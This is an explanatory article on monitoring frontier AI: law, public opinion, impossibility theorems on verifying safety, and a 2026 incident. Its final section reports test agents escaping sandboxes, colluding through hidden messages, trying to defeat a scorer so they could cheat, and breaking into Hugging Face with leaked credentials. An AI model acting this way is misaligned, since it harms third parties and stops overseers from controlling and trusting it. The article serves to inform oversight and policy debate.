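# Monitoring AI in democratic societies: the laws, the ethics and the argument from uncontrollable risks

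## What monitoring AI means and who is calling for it

Monitoring artificial intelligence means that people outside the team that makes an AI system collect information about the system and the company that builds it, and can act on what they find. A monitoring regime is the set of rules, legal or voluntary, under which they work. The idea that outsiders should monitor AI systems entered general politics in 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Many governments and several heads of AI companies now say they want such oversight, but they agree much less on what the outsiders should see and who they should be.

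Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A developer trains one by using software to adjust billions of numerical settings until the model's output scores well on examples and exercises. Nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line, so even the developer has to experiment to find out what it will do. Lawmakers who need a sharp boundary often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them.

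An AI agent is a system, usually built around a frontier model, that plans and takes a series of actions with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a programmer's command line. This is a large change for anyone monitoring AI, because a chatbot waits for the next question after each answer, while an agent can take hundreds of steps before a person looks again.

Misalignment is behaviour consistently directed at a goal that conflicts with what the developer or user intended, so a single wrong answer does not count. For example, a coding agent rewarded for every automatic test its program passes might learn to rewrite the tests. The agent would be competently doing what its training rewarded, not malfunctioning.

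Loss of control is a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. *The artificial intelligence we want*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western Europe (UNRIC), attributes this definition to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions that could together cause it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that lets the system do so. A monitor can look for the first two in the model itself, but the third depends on the company's safeguards, including limits on which networks an agent can reach and who reads its logs.

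### Three activities under one name

Politicians and journalists use the word "monitoring" for at least three jobs. The first is testing a model before release, when evaluators give it tasks and record what it can do and how it tends to behave. The second is reviewing records of how the model behaves with real customers, to find misuse or behaviour that the tests missed. The third is supervising the company, which means examining its security, internal rules and incident files, and checking whether managers kept their public promises. Medicine divides the work in the same way, between clinical trials, side-effect reporting and factory inspections.

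The jobs cover different periods, and a law that provides for only one of them can leave a long gap. A company might finish training a model in January, let its own engineers use it as an agent from February, and sell it from June. An evaluator who arrives in May sees the model three months after it started work, and a monitor of customer use sees nothing until June. Only a supervisor with authority over the company's conduct can ask what the agent did in March. The Hugging Face break-in happened in this early period, during an evaluation that itself gave rise to the harm.

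These kinds of monitoring also intrude on different people. Testing before release affects hardly anyone outside the company. Supervision exposes trade secrets and employees' work. Watching a model in use can mean reading what people typed to it, sometimes about their health or marriages.

### How ethical principles became legal duties

Calls for human oversight of AI predate the current generation of models. In 2019 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles for AI that include transparency, safety and accountability. A revision in 2024 added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm. UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021. They agreed that it should always be possible to trace responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing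 legal entity, and that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance. A monitoring law that used one AI system to read everyone's conversations with another would come close to breaching the commitment on mass surveillance.

Neither text is legally binding. A principle becomes a legal duty when a legislature decides who must follow it, what they must do and who may check. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 does this for human oversight. Once the relevant articles apply, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. A national regulator can fine either for failing. The ethical idea is the same as UNESCO's, but under the Act a court can judge whether a particular company has followed it.

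The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, wrote the principles into a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, was the first binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it must provide for transparency and oversight suited to the risk, hold someone accountable for violations of rights, offer remedies to those affected, and keep assessing risks throughout a system's life. They must also have an independent body to check compliance.

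The convention is weakest on the frontier-model risks that cause the most concern. Each state may apply the duties directly to private companies or deal with them by "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. In the example above, the company whose unreleased agent misbehaved in March would probably argue that the treaty did not apply, though a break-in at another firm would make that argument hard to sustain.

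### The calls for oversight, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that works on risks from technology, published an open letter in which AI researchers asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, but not for a regulator. Another letter from the institute, in March 2023, asked all laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months and listed tracking of highly capable systems among the measures governments should set up. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who then founded his own AI company, as Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but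 named no measures.

Governments followed that November, when the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared at Bletchley Park in England that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic harm, and that its developers had a particularly strong responsibility to test it. Calls for enforceable rules then grew. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and former heads of government, asked for binding international limits by the end of 2026, according to The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN*.

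By 2026 the mix of signatories was unusual enough to make news. In March the Future of Life Institute brought together Steve Bannon, the American Federation of Teachers, church groups and the actors' union behind 34 principles for AI. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a page from the campaign Stop the Race to Replace, gives the wording on oversight. It calls for a body with the power to prohibit and override, "not industry self-regulation", to review highly autonomous systems before development if they are not obviously controllable. According to Dawn, critics in Silicon Valley and the White House call the institute's work doomerism that would hand the lead to China.

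Appeals also came from inside the industry. Employees signed a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Warnings from people who build the systems deserve attention because they see evidence that others do not. But they also have commercial reasons to prefer some rules to others, and a long list of signatures is stronger evidence that people are alarmed than that the risk is large.

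On 21 September 2026 the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a declaration among political leaders. News reports put the number of states at 22, but the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission, because two of the leaders are Finnish. The states include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with sufficient access, and governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also say UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models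 cross capability thresholds.

The declaration creates none of this. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, it is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at launch. This is a serious absence because the United States and China lead the development of the technology. The signatories also did not ask for a slowdown. Stubb would personally like a UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but according to Enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report of his interview with Politico, he wants to leave the form open so that nobody rejects the idea merely for its link with the UN. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reports that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the initiative days after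 listing "runaway artificial intelligence" among three existential threats.

### What the American public wants

In US polls, the public sides with the declarations by wide margins. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research survey of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more worried (76%) than Republicans (54%), but about eight in ten of all adults said it was extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 66% wanted more regulation, six points higher than in December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Among Republicans, 61% wanted more.

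When YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* in mid-September, most thought the country needed to develop AI, and faster than China, yet they preferred to slow it down. In a Quinnipiac University poll, reported in Arabic in El Balad's *استطلاع* ("Poll"), 47% would slow the development of powerful systems while someone assesses their safety, 30% would pause it, 14% would keep the present pace and 5% would speed up. The poll also found that 86% backed making companies comply with independent safety standards. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, reports that Americans accept AI for tasks from scheduling to diagnosis but generally want a person to review the result.

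These majorities should not carry too much weight. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing to "safety standards", and someone who favours them may still object to an official reading chatbot conversations. Navigator Research also found that people rank AI below inflation and the economy.

The answers about trust are more useful to someone drafting a law. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% said neither party could be trusted to handle AI well, and in Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Navigator's respondents most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry. So the public wants AI monitored, but many people distrust the two obvious candidates, government and the industry. Independent experts might do it instead, but they are unelected, and a legislature would have to decide who can dismiss them.

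### Where Washington stands after November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January 2027. President Trump, who opposes binding safety mandates, keeps his veto until January 2029. In September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that relies largely on internal and external auditors. He has also encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

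Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours much stricter rules, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to end debate, so on that count a united Democratic party needs four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the party would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Democrats may not all vote together, either. According to Legal 500's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), an analysis for companies, they agree on the need for guardrails but differ over licensing, federal charters, liability and tax.

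Proposals circulating in early December included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" to ensure that companies could stop their systems. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no clear consensus on which proposals could reach a final bill or whether federal rules should override state laws. Legal 500 expects a federal override to become much less likely, which would leave California, New York, Colorado, Texas and Illinois setting the rules that companies follow.

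From January the new majority in Congress can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and it can attach narrower measures to spending or defence bills that he would be reluctant to veto. Leading Democrats on House committees have already asked five developers of frontier models to tell Congress about any safety or misalignment incident no more than 48 hours after detecting it. Barring a major incident, hearings and targeted measures look more likely than a comprehensive statute before the 2028 election.

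### What a democracy asks of a monitor

Human control of AI is compatible with any form of government. The foreign ministers of Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, two monarchies, signed the September declaration, as did the prime ministers of Denmark and Canada. But a democracy has to require more of the people who monitor AI.

In a democratic society, monitoring AI first needs a basis in law. A monitor may collect only what a statute allows, and companies and users can read the limits in advance. Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights sets this condition for any interference by a public authority with private life. A monitor who demands records or blocks a release must also give reasons specific enough for the company to contest, and a court or another body that neither side controls must be able to reverse the decision. Voters should know the rules and, as far as possible,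 the findings. Some findings, such as a working method of attack, will have to stay secret, but someone answerable to the legislature should still see them.

The arrangements in Washington fall short of this. The 48-hour request is public, but no statute obliges a company to answer it, so a company that ignores it breaks no law and one that finds it excessive has no ruling to appeal. The same is true of the voluntary accord. Even a monitor with a proper statute is also limited by the test of proportionality, under which courts ask whether a measure goes further than its purpose needs.

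A legislator therefore has to make several decisions in order. The first is whether the argument that advanced AI may escape human control holds up, both in theory and against the incidents of 2026. The answer affects how much intrusion the risk can justify, which in turn limits the choice between monitoring risky uses and monitoring powerful models. The next decision is about the means of monitoring, which are company reports, auditors and evaluators with access to the companies, and outside observation of computing power, the conduct of agents and public evidence. The power to stop a system comes after that, because whoever holds it will need the information that monitoring produces. The last decision is how to control the monitors, which should be covered in the same bill.

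## The theoretical case that AI cannot be fully controlled

Supporters of the uncontrollability argument usually say that advanced AI may escape human control, perhaps irreversibly, so someone should oversee it before it does harm. The argument needs five premises, and mathematics can establish only one of them, although some supporters say that mathematicians have proved the argument.

1. No single procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether running it will cause harm. This is mathematical.
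2. Advanced AI systems are general enough for that limit to matter in practice, so inspection before release cannot guarantee their safety. This is empirical, because it depends on how companies build the systems.
3. Some of these systems will pursue goals that their developers did not intend, and will have the capability and the opportunity to act on them. This is empirical.
4. The harm could be too large or too lasting for anyone to put right afterwards. This is empirical too.
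5. A society should guard against harm of that kind before anyone has shown that it is likely, even at some cost to companies and users. This is a judgement about values.

A reader can accept the theorems and still reject the case for monitoring AI companies. An engineer might expect companies to use only designs they can check, and a civil libertarian might agree on all the facts but think monitoring would sacrifice too much privacy. Someone alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, meanwhile, can support monitoring without relying on a theorem. The theorems matter to legislators mainly because they limit what any monitor can guarantee.

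### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of telling, from a program's text and its input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. A program that counts to ten halts, while one that keeps adding one to a number never does. Running the program answers the question only if it halts, because a program that has run for a year might still halt the next day.

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine whether any given program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a checker could always predict this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the checker predicts it will halt and halting if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability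 of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author who looks up her own entry and does the opposite makes the catalogue wrong.

Computer scientists call such a question undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer it correctly, in finite time, for every case. Many cases can still be easy. For example, the program that counts to ten will clearly stop. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others do not, no single procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. Whether a program ever harms anyone is a question of this kind.

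### Why a perfect harm-checker cannot exist

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the best human minds. They assumed that engineers had a perfectly secure box in which to examine the machine and could state precisely what counts as harm. They then asked whether the engineers could tell, without ever making a mistake, when it is safe to let the machine act.

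Suppose they had a function, Harm, that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether running the one on the other will harm people. A second function, Control, would block the program if the answer was yes and let it run if the answer was no. To show that Harm cannot exist, Alfonseca and colleagues construct a program called HaltHarm, which has two steps:

1. Run program T on input I.
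2. Harm people.

The program T and its input I can specify any computation, such as a search for a number with some unusual property. HaltHarm first runs T on I, which harms nobody because the computation has no contact with the outside world. It then carries out an explicitly harmful act that takes a finite time. The computer reaches this second step only if the first finishes, so HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I.

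Suppose the engineers run Harm on this program. If the answer is "harmful", they know that T halts, and if it is "harmless", that T runs forever. Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and every I, which Turing proved impossible. A perfect Control function cannot exist either, because anyone could tell which programs were harmful by seeing which ones it blocked.

The proof is short and correct, but it depends on assumptions that the paper's title leaves out. It concerns a single method that must work for all programs. To extend it to one superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can simulate any other program, that its input, the state of the world, can include any program, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They also use Turing's idealised computer, which never runs out of memory or time.

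The definition of containment is also strict. A control strategy must stop the machine whenever it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A box that nobody ever opens fails this test because it blocks harmless actions too. So does a cautious regulator who sometimes turns down a safe system. The theorem therefore does not rule out such a regulator, which most legislators would accept.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate checks remain possible, and that engineers might make their error rate very small but could not eliminate it. Even rare errors add up when there are many agents. If a checker misses one in a million harmful actions and agents attempt ten million, it will miss about ten.

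### What Yampolskiy claims and what he proves

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues more broadly in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that nobody can fully control advanced AI. He deliberately considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and uses a self-driving car to illustrate four kinds of control. Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without being told to, because exercise would be good for the passenger.

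His formal proof deals with explicit control. An AI given the order "Disobey!" cannot comply, because obeying the order means disobeying it. The logic holds but establishes very little, since no person or machine can carry out a self-contradictory order. A car that cannot follow "Disobey!" may still stop every time someone tells it to, which is all that a law on emergency shutdown needs.

For delegated control, he instead argues that an AI acting on what wiser future humans would want would no longer answer to the people alive today. He treats the two middle kinds as trade-offs between safety and control that guarantee neither. The rest of his case draws on impossibility results from other fields, such as control theory, mostly through quotations that he acknowledges he had to cherry-pick. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, grade such results in a table. They list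 the impossibility of containing AI as proven. They give the uncontrollability of AI a qualified yes, with a mark for proofs that are not rigorous and the note "under degenerate conditions", meaning in an extreme special case.

In *On monitorability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2024) argues that nobody can monitor advanced AI reliably. He defines monitorability as the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities and unsafe effects early enough to intervene before they occur, so his argument is less of a threat to monitoring laws than it first seems. He reasons that large models acquire abilities nobody planned, that people cannot follow how the models work inside, and that humans react much more slowly than software. These are reasonable empirical claims, and he concludes with suitable caution that accurate prediction is "likely to be impossible". He accepts that developers may be able to predict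 some specific capabilities, and he recommends AI observatories that would gather information about advanced systems in one place.

Most monitoring laws don't require anyone to predict a model's abilities. If an evaluator discovers that a model can break into company networks and the developer then restricts the model, the monitoring has worked, though it failed by Yampolskiy's definition because nobody predicted the ability. His point is strong only where a new ability could do serious damage before anyone notices it.

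### What evidence can and cannot confirm

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, is more precise about where checking fails. He imagines an AI assistant that writes small programs and a gatekeeper that decides, from the code alone, whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for allowing programs and another for refusing them. Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time, but the search for that evidence has no time limit. Pérez-Acle then considers three simple requirements: a program must never perform a forbidden action (in his example, opening a safe), its published report must read the same whichever of two secret memos it received, and it must eventually answer every customer.

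| Rule | Can evidence confirm every breach? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never reveal the secret | No | No |
| Answer every customer eventually | No | No |

If the program opens the safe, it has broken the prohibition, and nothing it does later can undo that. But the safe being closed so far does not prove that the program will leave it closed at the next step. Pérez-Acle illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two prime numbers, as 8 is the sum of 3 and 5. Mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted it in almost three centuries. His program checks the even numbers in turn and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes.

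The program checks even numbers in turn and is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. It is a few lines long and anyone can read it. The conjecture has no exceptions below four quintillion, so a gatekeeper who watched the program for years would see only good behaviour. When Pérez-Acle ran it, it checked every even number up to 2,000,004 and passed every test. To certify that it would always be safe, the gatekeeper would have to prove the conjecture.

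Confidentiality is harder because some breaches can't be proved. The gatekeeper runs the program once with each secret memo and compares the two reports. If the first lines differ, the program has clearly leaked something about the secret. But one report may have three lines while the other has only two so far. If the second run never publishes again, the program has leaked. If the second run is just slow, there may be no leak, and the gatekeeper can't be sure of distinguishing the two cases after any finite wait. The duty to answer has the same difficulty. A customer who has waited a month may still get an answer tomorrow, and the fact that earlier customers got answers is no evidence that the next one will.

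A longer rulebook does not help. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program, about as long as the rulebook, that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be wrong. Because the rulebook never certifies an unsafe program, no such certificate exists and the safe stays shut. The program is therefore safe, but the gatekeeper cannot confirm this from that rulebook.

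### Every program and this program

All of these results concern what one method can do across every possible program, but some writers draw a wider conclusion from them. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution to the AI alignment problem* (2026) uses the theorems of Turing and the logician Kurt Gödel to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously, had already objected to this kind of inference in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers regularly prove things about particular programs that they have written with proof in mind.

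Research on very small machines supports CSER. The preprint *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) cites about 40 abstract machines as a sign of how hard prediction is. Each had only five internal states, and experts believed they would run forever but could not prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the behaviour of every five-state machine. The general problem of predicting whether a machine will run forever remains undecidable, but people solved these cases one by one.

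CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine would run arbitrary programs, since engineers could build it not to. This objection has weakened since 2021. AI agents now routinely write and run code in general-purpose languages, so it looks more plausible that advanced AI is general enough for the theorems to apply. But the ability to run any program does not mean that a system will run a harmful one. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any computation, and nobody concludes from this that people are uncontrollable. CSER accepts that complex programs can be very hard to predict in practice, and regards this as a serious source of risk. Engineers have to measure that risk, however, because it cannot be calculated from Turing's theorem.

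Pérez-Acle tried to measure how often the difficulty arises. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths, and tested each by watching it for a fixed number of steps. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test caught every unsafe program among the shortest but missed 30.2% of those among the longest. With 32 steps, the share missed among the longest fell to 0.2%, and with 128 or more the test missed none. The test for confidentiality, however long it ran, still wrongly refused between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, because those programs published the same endless report at different speeds. He concludes that the obstacle is "adversarial, not typical".

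These figures should reassure legislators only a little. Pérez-Acle does not claim that they describe deployed agents, and a frontier model is not a random string of instructions. Developers select models partly by their test results. If that selection favours a model that behaves well mainly when it detects a test, the model is more like a program written to defeat the checker than a random one, even though nobody intended it. Experiments and incident records are needed to establish how often this happens.

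Another reason not to rest the case for monitoring on the theorems alone is that they apply to all software. Alfonseca and colleagues noted in 2016 that people run billions of programs without proof that opening a phone app will not set off a nuclear war, and are right not to worry. The researchers thought it unclear whether this practical safety would carry over to superintelligence, and wrote that computability theory could not answer the question. If AI deserves closer supervision than phone apps, the reason has to be what AI systems can do and how they behave.

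### Time limits and designs that always halt

One way round undecidability is to set a time limit. If a program may run for no more than an hour, a gatekeeper can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and see whether it opens the safe. A time limit makes all three of Pérez-Acle's rules checkable, as long as the duty to answer covers a fixed number of customers. Lawyers do the same when they set deadlines. Nobody can prove that a company will never report an incident, but after 48 hours anyone can check whether it met a 48-hour deadline.

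The difficulty is how long checking takes. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must sometimes spend roughly the whole time limit on a program, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts. He tested eight checkers, each against a program written to defeat it, at eight time limits. The checker that ran the program for the full time was right every time, while the other seven, including one that ran it for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden command, were always wrong. A full check of an agent that will work for three months would take about three months, and the sandbox would have to simulate every website and customer the agent would meet.

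He also proves that, for programs with limited memory, a checker that is always right needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. This weakens the hope that a small, well-understood AI could certify a large one. A small checker can still catch many faults, but it is not guaranteed to catch them all.

Another way around the problem is to build only systems that are certain to halt. Many neural networks, the kind of software behind current AI models, perform a fixed number of operations for each output, so they always halt. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build AI from parts with proven properties instead of verifying an arbitrary system afterwards. If a network always halts and takes inputs of a fixed size, a checker can in principle try every possible input, but in practice there are quickly too many to test. An input of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text,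 has roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible values, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter, in which a judging program examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. If the judging program is right, no unacceptable output gets through, whatever the network does. The main difficulty, they say, is specifying what is unacceptable. It is easy to write a filter that blocks the name of a poison, but one that recognises every harmful plan in every context would need much of the judgement that people hoped to find in the AI itself.

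Agents bring back the original problem because, although a language model computes each piece of text in a fixed number of steps, an agent runs the model in a loop that may never end. The filter's guarantee for a single output does not cover the combined effect of a long series of outputs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper, proposes a counter that forces the agent to stop after a set number of steps. It adds that halting makes alignment possible to check but does not make a system aligned. An agent can still do a great deal of damage before the counter stops it.

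Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that a halting design helps only while the system stays the same. He proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system that rewrites itself, whether a safety property will survive the next change. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because an AI general enough for the job would need the same verification. He concludes that only narrow systems that have stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This result also concerns every possible change, so it does not prevent a developer from fixing one version of a model, checking it, and checking the next version before release. However, a certificate for one version provides no guarantee for the next.

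### What a legislator may infer

The one firm conclusion the theorems justify is that no certificate of safety can be complete. No general procedure can supply a proof that a frontier model will never cause harm, and nobody has supplied one for any current frontier model. If a law required developers to provide such a proof, regulators would have to refuse every model unless they accepted signed claims that nobody could support.

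A certificate is more accurate and more useful if it names the version, the rule and the conditions of the test. "Version 4 is safe" is too broad a claim, but an auditor can check that "Version 4 did not contact an outside network in 10,000 test runs of up to eight hours". The test results also allow a rough estimate of the remaining risk. With no failures in 10,000 independent runs, a statistician can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.03% a run, provided that real use resembles the tests. If customers start a million runs a day, there could still be up to 300 failures a day.

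Pérez-Acle's results also suggest how to word a duty. Evidence can confirm that a program did something visible, such as publishing a signed statement before it acted, but not that it will never do something. A monitor could therefore verify compliance with a duty to record each authorisation before an agent uses a network, though this would not show that the agent used the network well. For prohibitions, a legislator can require companies to block the forbidden action while the system runs, or to allow only systems that pass a deliberately strict test. The Linux operating system applies such a test to small programs that run in its core. It accepts only those its checker can prove safe, so it rejects some harmless ones. An AI law on the same model would keep some good products off the market, and its sponsors should say so in advance.

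If monitoring can prove a breach but no amount of testing can confirm the safety of every safe system, that is a reason to monitor AI systems after release as well as test them beforehand. A regulator who stopped monitoring at release would give up the kind of evidence that can be conclusive. This holds however small the risk is, though a small risk would justify less intrusion.

None of this shows that any particular AI system will escape control, or that escape is likely. The limits that Turing found in 1936 also apply to ordinary software, such as payroll programs. To judge how likely a loss of control is, legislators have to look at what AI systems have done.

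## What the incidents of 2026 show about loss of control

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which showed that agents can attack third-party companies in practice. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, however. To estimate how likely a repeat is, a legislator would need to know how many agents had the same opportunity and did not take it, and companies rarely publish that figure.

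The details of an incident can also help decide between two explanations, but only if one explanation predicts those details better than the other does. Weak network security makes a break-out more likely whatever the agents' goals are, so the break-out alone is poor evidence about those goals. Attempts to hide it are better evidence, because an agent that had simply made a mistake would have no reason to hide it.

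It also matters who chose the evidence. Most of what the public knows about the Hugging Face incident comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August and from three outside researchers to whom the company gave access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both non-profit groups that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems.

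### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In each task, an agent had to use one specified flaw to obtain a secret string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. It ran the agents in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and they got out through that server.

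About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of them (22%). Of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another, 93% came from that group. An agent that could not succeed honestly, and had a lot of time, kept looking for another way.

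### From stray notes to a break-in

The behaviour first appeared in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package server. On 12 May another agent that lacked a file left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet. In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server, and on 4 July their activity crashed it.

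OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the messages, and restarted its tests on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. Within hours some of them had reached the internet again. On the evening of 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

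Early on, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts, the records of what each agent wrote and did, and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat this scorer, which OpenAI was not using. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

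The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and shared them. The next day agents extracted confidential files from the company, then ran their own commands on its servers. About 700 agents took part. In under 13 hours they went from a single server process to administrator access across several of Hugging Face's systems. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

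OpenAI believes the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, who traced messages back to the agents that wrote them, think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Under either explanation, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nobody had asked them to.

### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Hugging Face did more to end the attack than OpenAI's security team, which did not yet know about it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July, by which time OpenAI had received several warnings.

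| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents kept using the server this way in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | Staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that the crashed server had an unauthorised administrator | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing on 7 July |
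| 17 July | OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's public announcement of a break-in | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged new activity around the package server | Responders traced it and linked it to Hugging Face the next day |

OpenAI was able to stop its agents once it tried, but it took nine days to find them all. On 20 July it stopped the ExploitGym runs, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and told Hugging Face what it had found. It told the public a day later. By 23 July staff had reported that every use of that family of research models was shut down, and on 25 July the company halted all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found one more version still running.

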